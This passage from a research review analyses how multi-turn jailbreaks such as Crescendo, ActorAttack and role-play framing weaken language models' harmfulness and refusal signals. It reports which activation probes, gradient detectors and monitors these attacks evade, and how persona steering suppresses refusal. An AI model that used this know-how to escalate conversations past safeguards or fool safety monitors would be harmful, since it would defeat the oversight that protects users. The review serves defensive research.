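|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.0% | 58.5% | 13.7% |
| Circuit breakers with conversations | 10.0% | 16.5% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.7% |

Multi-turn data made circuit breakers much more effective, which supports the diagnosis by Bullwinkel and colleagues. But the model then refused half of the harmless prompts. As Lu and colleagues point out, a model that refuses indiscriminately will resist attacks, so the attack-success figures don't show that the model has learned to recognise harm in conversations. The training conversations also came from the same researchers as ActorAttack, so ActorAttack is not a fully independent test.

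### Directions fitted to whole conversations

Husieva and Alvarez ran a larger study on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used three attacks, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through a network of fictional actors linked to it, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan a strategy and carry it out turn by turn. Each attack had 20 attempts per goal and at most ten turns per attempt. They read activations at the last token of the attacker's message, which is the usual request-end position, and at the end-of-turn marker right after it.

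Harm in a conversation could come from the current message, from the history, or from their combination. To separate these sources, Husieva and Alvarez gave the model four versions of the context at each turn:

| Context | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole conversation up to that turn |
| None | The current message alone |
| Neutral filler | The harmful goal, stated plainly, after harmless turns that match a real attack in number and length |
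| Compressed | The whole conversation inside one user message |

They also computed four directions, all as differences in means:

| Direction | Subtraction | Position |
|---|---|---|
| $v_{\text{inst}}$, single request | Harmful minus harmless goals, each presented alone | Last token of the message |
| $v_{\text{ctrl}}$, depth control | The same goals, each after harmless filler turns | Last token of the message |
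| $v_{\text{final}}$, conversation | Final turns of attacks minus final turns of harmless conversations | Last token of the message |
| $v_{\text{post}}$, outcome | Final turns of successful attacks minus final turns of failed ones | End-of-turn marker |

The goals for the harmfulness directions came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The researchers then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from WildJailbreak, chosen to differ from the training goals.

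A late turn of an attack differs from a single request in depth, because it follows a lot of other text, and in content, because that text is part of the attack. The neutral filler reproduces only the depth. The conversation direction $v_{\text{final}}$ had the highest AUROC overall and was consistent across layers, while the control direction $v_{\text{ctrl}}$ and the single-request direction varied more and were weaker in early layers. Depth alone therefore does not explain why $v_{\text{final}}$ detected harm better.

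A smaller result in *ALTSTEER* (2026) also suggests that harmless history has little effect by itself. The paper describes a steering method that switches on when an activation score indicates a request the model would refuse. Adding one harmless exchange on a related topic before each harmful request lowered the share of requests that triggered the switch only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

In Husieva and Alvarez's main results, AUROC rose from early to late turns, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Separation was strongest with the full conversation and in the middle to late layers. It was generally weaker with the current message alone or with the conversation compressed into one message. Directions fitted to one attack worked to some extent on the others, but least well when X-Teaming was one of the attacks. The directions for different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity. The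 paper presents nearly all these values as charts, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the differences.

### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | The model's final reply | The end of the user's message |
| Examples that define "harmful" | Single exchanges | Attack conversations, for the strongest direction |
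| What changes | Turns kept before an identical reply | Stage of the conversation and type of context |
| Measure | Share of tokens that a classifier labels harmful | AUROC between harmful and harmless conversations |

Different choices of examples and measures are enough to produce an apparent conflict, even with the same activations. In the toy model with two activation values per token, the mean projections onto the single-request direction were 5.8 for harmful requests and 0.8 for harmless ones, so the threshold halfway between them is 3.3. Suppose the last turns of two escalating attacks produce $(5,0)$ and $(3,0)$, while harmless conversations produce $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, as the harmless requests did. The attacks have projections of 3.0 and 1.8, so a classifier with the old threshold labels both harmless. Yet both projections are higher than the harmless ones of 1.4 and 0.2, so the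 AUROC is still 1.0. Fitting a new direction to these four conversations gives $(4,-1)$, which also separates them perfectly but has a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to the old direction.

Bullwinkel and colleagues asked whether a classifier built on single exchanges would still label the text harmful. Husieva and Alvarez mostly asked whether any direction fitted to conversations could separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The answers to these two questions can differ without contradicting each other.

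The harmfulness reading also depends on where it is taken. The end of the user's message reflects what the user has been asking for, while the reply's tokens depend on how the model has interpreted the request. In the single-message attacks measured by Chua and colleagues, rewritten requests looked harmless before the reply, but the harm signal returned while the model wrote its answer. Escalating conversations may show the opposite pattern, with a detectable harm signal in the later messages and a faint one in the answer, but no experiment has taken both readings in the same conversations with the same reference examples.

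The studies also disagree about the effect of moving a conversation's history into one message. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this hardly changed their readings, whereas Husieva and Alvarez found that it generally made harmful and harmless conversations harder to separate. Husieva and Alvarez's result may simply reflect a mismatch in format, since their strongest direction came from conversations with separate turns.

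### Whether the attacks leave the harmfulness signal intact

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the harmfulness signal. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, and reconciling the two readings does not require it.

Separability rises partly because of how the attacks are designed. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and ActorAttack holds back harmful content until late in the conversation, so a reader would also find the harm easier to spot near the end. Husieva and Alvarez mention this explanation. Separation is stronger with the full history, so the current message isn't the only source of the signal, but the history also contains more words about the harmful subject. Husieva and Alvarez did not run a text-only classifier on the same turns, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from wording.

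The test goals make this worse because the harmless ones are mostly everyday questions, such as how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag or who sits on the US Supreme Court, whereas the training goals came in pairs on the same topic. A direction that detected only the conversation's topic could separate these harmless test goals from the harmful ones quite well.

The neutral-filler control also leaves a gap. It puts the plainly stated goal after the filler instead of the message the attacker actually sent, so it differs from a real attack in both the history and the last message. Adding a condition with the attacker's final message after neutral filler would isolate the effect of the attack's history.

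The toy example shows that a signal can weaken even when AUROC is perfect. Testing for suppression requires comparing the projection of the same harmful request inside and outside the conversation, or comparing the harmfulness signal between successful and failed attacks. Husieva and Alvarez compared successful and failed attacks only to build the outcome direction.

They call the outcome direction "refusal-related", but it is a poor substitute for a refusal direction. A judge model scored each conversation's last reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack. A failed attack can therefore end in a refusal or in a vague, useless answer. They say in an appendix that readings at this position predict an attack's outcome and do not directly measure refusal. These readings therefore differ from the refusal projections that other researchers have tracked falling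 turn by turn.

The low similarity between the harmfulness and outcome directions is also unsurprising. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and a proper refusal direction were nearly orthogonal in Llama 2 even on single requests. Directions computed from different tokens and different comparisons usually have low similarity, so the low value doesn't show that the attack separated the two signals.

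Husieva and Alvarez's study is correlational, as they acknowledge, so it does not show that the signal affects whether the model refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusal in role-play jailbreaks by editing activations at the start of the reply. A comparable test here would strengthen the conversation direction in a late turn and check whether the model refuses. Husieva and Alvarez leave such interventions to future work.

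### Ordinary conversation also moves the activations

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run a neutral-filler control, in which unrelated harmless turns come before the same harmful reply. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of escalation from the effect of any prior conversation.

That effect can be large. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, monitored six models that used tools over many steps. They recorded the last token's activation $h_0$ after the system prompt and $h_{t+1}$ after each new piece of text, such as a user message or a tool's output. They then measured the total shift along a safety direction $u$:

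$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} (h_{i+1} - h_i)^\top u = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^\top u$$

The score depends only on the current activation and a fixed starting point, because the intermediate terms cancel. The researchers, however, describe it as evidence that accumulates over the conversation.

In the ASEval benchmark, about a quarter of the steps carry the attack and the rest are ordinary. With a plain difference-in-means direction, the highest score in each run separated attacked runs from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.71. Harmless text also moved the activations along the direction, and the score peaked at the opening step in 17% to 100% of attacked runs, depending on the model.

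Wang and colleagues then removed from the direction the average shift that harmless steps cause and the main ways those shifts vary. This raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.98 and the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, with no increase in false alarms. In one Qwen model, the removed components reflected the position in the conversation, the difference between user messages and tool outputs, and which tool the agent had used. On a second benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, every turn advanced the attack, and even the original direction separated the runs almost perfectly.

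Some of the movement towards "benign" in Bullwinkel's experiment may therefore come from this ordinary drift. Their classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it had no examples of how a long harmless conversation changes the activations.

When the score passed a threshold, the monitor by Wang and colleagues also inserted a reminder containing the suspicious text and an instruction not to carry out the task. Attack success fell from 97% to 52% on ASEval and from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk. A safety reminder in the middle of a conversation can thus restore many refusals in models with unaltered weights, at least when inserted right before the next action.

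### Single-turn detectors in long conversations

If harm stays detectable in late turns, a detector built for single requests might still work when applied to a conversation. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient shows how a model's weights would have to change to make a given output more likely. GradSafe pairs the user's text $x$ with a short agreeing reply $t$, such as "Sure", and computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on that reply for a small set of safety-critical weights $\theta_S$. It then compares this gradient with the average gradient for known unsafe prompts:

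$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\, t),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

A high GradSafe score means that training the model to agree to the text would push its weights in the same direction as training it to agree to an unsafe prompt. To apply GradSafe to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored every window of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. The detector never received the model's replies.

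The results depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used for comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, three-message windows separated 537 human-written attacks from 183 AI-generated harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98, but from 2,000 real user conversations with an AUROC of only 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the AI-generated conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Not all of these flags are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately kept real conversations that contained jailbreak templates.

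The table gives the AUROC against the real conversations for different amounts of text.

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

For human-written attacks on Llama, more context made detection worse, even in conversations with seven or more user messages. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the harmless messages in a window contribute gradients unrelated to the harm. Husieva and Alvarez found that the full history gave the best separation for activations, but their best direction came from conversations, while GradSafe's reference comes from single prompts. In a small pilot with only 20 attacks, a reference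 built from multi-turn prompts reached an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.78 for the original. This suggests that a new reference may not be enough to improve detection.

Dilution cannot explain the Crescendo column, where the detector performed at chance even when it scored one message at a time. The wording is a more plausible cause, because Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal, and the harmful content usually appears in the model's replies, which GradSafe does not process.

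The scores below 0.5 may partly result from differences in conversation length. Successful Crescendo conversations averaged about three user messages, while more than half of the harmless conversations had more than three. Taking the highest score over more windows tends to raise the result, so the longer harmless conversations would tend to score higher. This doesn't explain the low score when GradSafe processed all the messages at once, so some of the effect is probably real.

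Crescendo can therefore evade single-turn methods whether they check the user's messages or the model's replies. GradSafe rates the user's messages as no more suspicious than ordinary ones, and Bullwinkel's classifier labels most of the resulting reply as harmless.

A probe can also fail because of how it combines its readings, as results from a much larger model show. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included multi-turn conversations but no very long inputs. To test long inputs, they placed a harmful request before, after or inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a classifier.

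| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long-input attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

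The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way, but combine the token scores differently. Averaging over a very long input almost completely hides a short harmful passage that the peak score reveals. The activations therefore contained information about the harmful passage in nearly all the long inputs that the averaging probe missed. With the peak score, however, the probe also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

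The sliding-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, largely fixed the problem with long inputs. It still missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. Gemini itself also did worse on conversations than on short attacks, so part of the difficulty for any method is judging intent spread over several messages. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports a similar limit for probes that guard against leaks of private information, and tracks how the activations drift over the conversation instead of scoring each turn separately.

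## The refusal signal measured turn by turn

The two main studies of escalating conversations tracked the harmfulness signal and did not measure refusal directly. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measured refusal by projecting the activations of Llama 3 8B onto the refusal direction at successive turns of a jailbreak conversation. In separate tests, the researchers changed the conversation's history and recorded how often the model still complied.

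Li and colleagues placed a reworded harmful request inside a role-play framing, in conversations of at most seven turns. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how badly it violated policy, and a conversation counted as a safety failure if any reply scored 5. Llama 3 8B failed on 89.0% of 50 HarmBench goals and 94.0% of the 100 JailbreakBench goals. Four other models, all released by early 2025, failed on 74.0% to 96.1% of the HarmBench goals. Li and colleagues read activations only in Llama 3 8B.

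### Four readings from one model

The paper gives these projections for the final layer:

| Input | Projection onto the refusal direction | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2.35 | – |
| Turn 1 | 0.13 | 94% |
| Turn 2 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Turn 3 | −0.0081 | 4% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each drop by the whole distance from the plain request to turn 3. For the first turn, that is

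$$\frac{2.35 - 0.13}{2.35 - (-0.0081)} = \frac{2.22}{2.3581} \approx 0.94$$

Li and colleagues describe the sequence as a monotonic decay, and the values do fall at every step. They attribute this to the model conditioning on its own earlier compliant replies, which move it further from refusal with each turn. That cannot explain most of the fall. They do not state the token position of the first reading, but if they took it before the model replied, as is usual, the conversation contained no earlier replies at that point. Even if they took it after the first reply, almost the whole change happened within one exchange.

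The model's own replies would have to explain the remaining fall of about 0.14 over turns 2 and 3. The researchers report no sample size or measure of spread for these projections, so a difference of 0.05 between two turns could be noise. Conversations also ended as soon as a reply scored 5, so only those in which the model had not yet fully failed could be measured at the next turn. The four values may therefore come from different sets of conversations, or from a single example.

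### Gradual drift or a single step

A second analysis in the same paper suggests a sudden change. Li and colleagues plotted final-layer activations in two dimensions and marked one region for refusal and another for compliance. At the first turn, the activations moved from the refusal region to the compliance region in one large step, and in later turns they made small moves within the compliance region. Li and colleagues conclude that a safety failure does not require gradual erosion, which is hard to reconcile with their account of the projections. The plotting method, t-SNE, keeps similar points close together but does not preserve distances, so the length of the jump means little, and the projections are better evidence for a single step.

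The paper's abstract mentions both a large first step and a small later drift, and both could be real. The first step depends on what the opening message contains, and only the drift could come from the buildup of turns. The paper also offers a Bayesian interpretation in which each turn is evidence that moves the model from a refusing hypothesis towards a complying one. Li and colleagues don't claim that models literally calculate this way. The interpretation fits sudden and gradual change equally well, so these data cannot test it.

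The first-turn reading of 0.13, about 5.5% of the plain request's projection, looks much like the effect of a role-play prompt in a single message. Chowdhury and colleagues found that when a role-play message defeated refusal, 7 to 14% of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained at the start of the reply. Their measure is a contrast within matched wrappers, while the first-turn reading is a raw projection, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, no multi-turn effect is needed to explain the first reading.

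The turn-by-turn numbers come from the final layer, but the gap between plain requests and the jailbreak conversations was widest around layer 12 of 32. A low projection at the final layer may indicate little more than that the reply won't open with an apology. Measuring the same sequence at layer 12 would give more information about the decision to refuse.

Other attacks show that a jailbreak can succeed without the refusal projection reaching zero. Li and colleagues took the strongest conversations produced by X-Teaming and ActorAttack and found that their refusal projections stayed substantially positive. They interpret this as only partial weakening of the model's safety features. Even so, on the HarmBench goals, X-Teaming succeeded against Llama 3 8B 85.5% of the time and ActorAttack 79.0%, compared with 89.0% for Li and colleagues' own method.

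One reason may be that a single direction captures only part of the decision. Kwon searched a small Qwen model for a direction that separated refused from answered requests during a weak prefill attack. The best direction across all layers and the first four generated tokens reached an AUROC of 0.727, while a probe on the whole activation reached 0.85. The test had only 70 requests, and the probe showed no such advantage in a model from another family.

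### Changing the history

Li and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time and reran the attack on Llama 3 8B with the JailbreakBench goals. Removing the accumulated history, so that the model received each message as a separate query, had the largest effect. It cut the model's failure rate by 25.5% from 94.0%, which leaves 68.5% if the cut is in percentage points or 70.0% if it is relative. Each goal still allowed several attempts, so neither figure is the success rate of a single message.

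The conversation history therefore contributed to the failures, but most of them also occurred without it. Li and colleagues go further, saying the result rules out isolated prompts as the explanation. The conference's abstract of the paper similarly attributes many failures to the evolving context "rather than isolated prompt vulnerabilities". The full paper's abstract says only that analysing isolated prompts does not fully capture these failures, which better fits a result where about seven goals in ten still failed without the history.

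Removing the role framing cut failures by 17.8%, and removing the milder wording cut them by 11.6%. History therefore had the largest effect on behaviour, but almost all of the drop in the projection came at the first turn, before much history existed. The projection and the failure rate reflect different things. Perhaps this is because early messages request less than the full harmful answer and give the model little to refuse, while later turns build up the material from which it can write that answer. This would be similar to what Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested about Crescendo, but the removal tests included no activation readings that could confirm it.

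A second set of tests kept the final message the same and changed only the history before it. The paper shows the effect sizes in a chart, so the table gives only their direction.

| Change to the history | Compliance with the final message |
|---|---|
| Parts shuffled into random order, averaged over three shuffles | Substantially lower |
| Each part cut to 30% or 50% of its length | Lower |
| Only the last two parts kept | Lower than with the last part alone |
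| A refusal inserted at the beginning, middle or end | Lower, especially when inserted late |
| First part replaced by a firm refusal | Lower, also among the strongest effects |

This is the paper's best evidence about conversations. The last message did not change, so the earlier text must have caused the differences. Li and colleagues describe the history as moving a latent state across a safety boundary, but they call this state an analytical construct and say that they intervened only on the text.

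Their narrower conclusions are less secure. They infer from the shuffling test that compliance depends on the path of the conversation rather than its content. But shuffling a continuing story also makes it incoherent, and the model may comply less with a request that no longer follows from what came before. Cutting each part short has a similar side effect because it leaves passages unfinished. The model also complied more with one part remaining than with two, which fits poorly with the idea of accumulation. The researchers suggest that middle turns act as noise once the opening is gone.

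The inserted refusals need a further control, such as a neutral sentence of the same length, because a refusal in the middle of a story also interrupts it, and the interruption alone might have lowered compliance. Replacing the first part with a refusal also removes the opening that set up the story. Late refusals had a larger effect, which suggests that nearby text matters more than distant text, but a late interruption is also closer to the final message.

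All these tests measured compliance through the judge's scores, and none measured the refusal projection. Inserting a refusal might restore the refusal signal, or it might lower compliance in some other way, such as by making a second refusal more consistent with the conversation. Li and colleagues say that without history the model returns to its default safe state at each turn, but they did not read the activations in that condition, and the model still failed on most goals.

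### Mild wording as a rival explanation

The plain request and the first turn differ in wording as well as in context. The plain request states the harm openly, while the conversation begins with a softened version inside a role-play. A model could produce a low refusal reading simply because the text in front of it sounds mild. The available readings make the problem visible when arranged by message and by context, assuming that the turn-1 reading came before the reply:

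| Message | No earlier turns | After earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2.35 | No reading |
| Reworded request in the role-play | 0.13 | 0.08, then −0.0081 |
| Harmless message | No reading | No reading |

The 94% fall is the difference between two rows of the first column, which differ in wording and framing but not in the number of earlier turns. To isolate the effect of the conversation, the researchers would have to put the plain request, word for word, after the earlier turns and measure the projection again. A value near 2.35 would mean the conversation had not weakened the model's response to openly harmful requests, while a value near 0.1 would mean it had.

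The bottom row matters too because the readings have no reference level for harmless messages. If harmless messages average about 0 at this layer, the first turn removed nearly all of the refusal signal. If they average −2, the signal fell only about halfway to the harmless level. For the same reason, the negative value at turn 3 does not show that the model crossed a boundary. Li and colleagues write that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing have low refusal activation, though they give no figures. The readings at turns 1 to 3 might therefore be typical of any conversation without an openly harmful request.

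Small changes in wording can affect this kind of measurement. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) builds a direction from matched harmful and neutral words, then scores every word in a model's vocabulary by how far it shifts the reading along that direction. Appending one word to an otherwise unchanged request was enough to shift the reading, and the researchers checked the ranking of words against the model's behaviour. Their direction comes from words rather than refusals, so it may not match the one Li and colleagues used.

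Wording is probably not the full explanation, though. Kwon's test of alarming words showed that a harmful request can cause a refusal without containing such words. But the requests in that test stated their purpose plainly, and nobody had softened them to avoid a refusal.

The closest existing control is the *ALTSTEER* test, in which one harmless exchange before an unchanged harmful request barely reduced how often the refusal score was positive. A positive score that drops by half is still positive, so this measure can miss a large fall in the scores. The earlier exchange was also harmless, so the test doesn't show what happens after the model complies with a harmful request.

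In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that process both images and text received a harmful request and then collected more and more tool outputs. Refusals failed more often as the outputs accumulated, and repeating the original request and image later in the context reduced those failures. The researchers attribute the pattern to dilution of the original request. They measured behaviour, not activations, but their result fits a refusal signal that depends heavily on whether the harm is stated prominently in the input. It also shows that context can weaken refusal even when nobody softens the request, so a low projection in a long conversation may not come from wording alone.

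### Refusals missing from the history

The signal stayed low over three turns partly because of the experimental design. When the model refused, fully or in part, Li and colleagues replaced the refusal in the history with a harmless substitute so they could study how past replies affect later ones. In an ordinary chat, a refusal normally stays in the context for every later turn, which gives the signal one natural way to recover. That source of recovery was missing at turns 2 and 3.

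Their own results suggest this source is substantial. Inserted refusals lowered compliance wherever they appeared. In another test, the researchers switched off the component that repeated unsuccessful turns, which they say had been leaving refusals in the history, and the failure rate fell by 19.7%. Some of that drop must come from making fewer attempts, so it is at most a rough measure of the refusals' effect. The effect of a past refusal also varies by model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an unrelated earlier refusal lowered later compliance in seven of nine models and raised it in two.

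The role-play framing was also in the input at every turn, so it could have lowered the signal again each time. To separate this from an effect of the earlier turns, an experimenter would have to remove the framing at turn 3 and keep the rest of the conversation.

Each conversation pursued one harmful goal throughout, and the judge scored every reply against that goal. Because the later messages continued the same request, the readings don't show whether the refusal signal stays low when the user moves to an unrelated harmful request.

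### A monitor that combines two signals

Li and colleagues propose a two-stage defence. The first stage would check the opening one or two turns for a professional persona combined with a softened request. They base this on the 17.8% reduction in failures when they removed the role framing. The second stage would follow the conversation and raise an alarm only if the refusal projection kept falling while the link between the model's activations and its assigned role grew. They require both signals because a threshold on the refusal projection alone would flag harmless conversations that naturally have low values.

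The second signal comes from an analysis of where in the text the role takes hold. Li and colleagues estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the conversation's outcome, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. It peaked at the names and professional titles that the role-play introduced. They illustrate this with a single request, and they describe the measure inconsistently, elsewhere calling it a similarity between the prompt and the generated tokens. A monitor could not calculate this during a conversation because the outcome is not yet known, so it would need a separate predictor trained on finished conversations.

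Most of the drop in the refusal signal occurs at the first turn, so a monitor that relied on a steady decline would have to detect changes of 0.05 to 0.09 on a scale where the plain request scores 2.35. The researchers expect the role signal to strengthen progressively, yet they report that named characters cause abrupt changes. Both signals might change almost completely in the first turn, in which case the first message could be almost as useful to a monitor as the whole conversation.

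Li and colleagues say that harmless conversations do not show the two signals together, but they report no test of this. Harmless fiction is the obvious possible counterexample, since it has named characters and, by their account, low refusal activation. Sheta and colleagues found that the choice of harmless examples matters a great deal when testing their gradient-based detector. The AI-generated conversations that made it look reliable were polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel, mostly two turns long. A fair test of the two-signal monitor would include real role-play and technical conversations as long as the attacks, and would report how many of them the monitor flagged.

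## Personas that hold or drift across a conversation

The low refusal readings that Li and colleagues reported may have come from the role-play framing rather than from the earlier turns. That suggests a simple explanation of carry-over, in which a model takes on a persona early in a conversation and refuses less for as long as the persona lasts. A persona here is a consistent character that the replies express, and the default is the helpful assistant that a developer trains the model to be. The explanation requires that a persona can suppress refusal and that it persists from turn to turn.

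### Steering towards a compliant persona

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a June 2026 paper by Viola Zhong and Qirui Li, tests whether a persona can suppress refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers gave each model system prompts that told it to answer every question fully, and others that told it to be evasive or refuse. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last prompt token as a "compliant persona" direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the model answered 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection.

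This direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, and exact opposites would give −1. Half of the system prompts told the model to withhold answers, so this "persona" direction may represent willingness to answer more than any character.

The table gives refusal rates for the steering alone and for the steering combined with a second edit.

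| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Steering at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Steering, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Steering, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Steering, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
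| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Steering, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Adding a refusal signal at layer 14, before the steering at layer 20, did not bring refusals back. Adding one at layer 22, after the steering, restored many of them. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal, but the persona acts as a gate between the refusal signal and the reply.

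### Where the gate sits

The researchers' choice of layer partly determined this result. They steered at layer 20, so the model's activations for the prompt were unchanged in earlier layers, including any refusal signal already formed there. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 therefore could not undo the steering, and removing it at layer 20 largely cancelled the vector they had just added. The removal at layer 22 is more informative because two further layers had processed the persona signal by then. Removing it there still restored most of Llama's refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. By layer 24 the removal was only about half as effective, probably because the effect had spread into other directions.

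The failure at layer 14 may not show that a working refusal signal was blocked, because the two edits together may have disrupted the text. In Llama, a safety classifier marked 98.1% of the replies in that condition as unsafe, but a GPT-4o judge gave them an average of only 0.01 for harmful information on a scale from 0 to 3.

The steering did not turn every lost refusal into a harmful answer either. In Llama, 42.2% of the steered replies counted as harmful and 56.2% as "degenerate", meaning neither a refusal nor harmful. Zhong and Li describe the degenerate replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. But some may be ordinary harmless answers, since the label also covered 25.9% of Qwen's replies without any steering, and the same steering left all the answers to 50 harmless questions coherent.

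The largest uncertainty is whether a persona that comes from text works the same way as one created by steering. Role-play text enters at the first layer, and the repair by Chowdhury and colleagues worked best in layers 10 to 12 of the same Llama model, well before layer 20. A role-play prompt may therefore prevent much of the refusal signal from forming, while steering at layer 20 blocks the signal after it has formed. Suppressing the persona also doesn't always restore refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba still succeeded 79.5% of the time after an edit that suppressed only the persona direction.

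### How the Assistant Axis works

To follow a persona through a conversation, researchers need a measure that they can apply to every reply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a different group from the one that developed X-Boundary, built one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role. A judge model marked how fully each reply adopted the role. For each role that the model played convincingly, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of its replies. They did the same for the model behaving normally, then subtracted:

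$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} \bar h_{j}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average for the default assistant, $\bar h_j$ is the average for role $j$, and $R$ is the number of roles. The higher a reply's projection onto $v$, the more it resembles the default assistant rather than some other character.

The axis resembles the main direction along which the role vectors vary, so it is more than an arbitrary contrast. Lu and colleagues found that direction by applying principal component analysis to the role vectors alone. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and analyst, with the default assistant close to one end. Its cosine similarity to $v$ was above 0.71 at the middle layer.

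The three models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when prompts cast them as a harmful character, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without such a prompt. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis cut the harmful replies significantly. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the models engaged with the question but redirected it towards a harmless answer.

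Zhong and Li computed the assistant axis and the refusal direction in their two smaller models and found them nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of −0.12 and −0.06. A model's position on the axis therefore does not measure its refusal signal. The model can move away from the assistant persona without its refusal projection falling, or the reverse.

### Drift over fifteen turns

To find out when models leave the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues had another AI model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional difficulties and the philosophy of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. At each turn, they averaged the activations over the reply's tokens and projected the result onto the axis.

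Coding conversations stayed in the assistant range throughout. Writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted in some of them, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices. In the emotional and philosophical conversations, all three models ended much further from the assistant, whichever model played the user, even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

The setup probably exaggerates how often personas drift, because the simulated user was instructed to evoke interesting persona behaviour, which real users seldom set out to do. The measure also depends on the words the model is writing, a weakness Kwon found in readings taken during a reply. A consoling reply will sound less like a technical consultant whatever persona produced it. The researchers did not measure the refusal signal in these conversations, so the drift by itself doesn't show that the models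 would have refused less.

### The latest message and the previous position

If a persona carries over, the model's position on the axis at one turn should depend on its position at the turn before. To study this, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and fitted a linear regression to predict the position of the model's reply to each one. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

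They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the most recent user message, not on where it was before. Requests for a bounded task, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept the model near the assistant persona. It moved away when users pressed it about its own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for a specific authorial voice. On this reading, personas mostly reset, and an ordinary technical question should bring the assistant back whatever came before it.

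The evidence fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because the researchers never used the previous position as a predictor. The weak prediction of movement doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a model retains nothing of its earlier position. Each reply's position then consists of a part that the latest message determines, which accounts for a share $R^2$ of the variance, plus noise that is independent from turn to turn. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the message-determined parts of two consecutive turns. The latest message then explains this share of the variance in movement:

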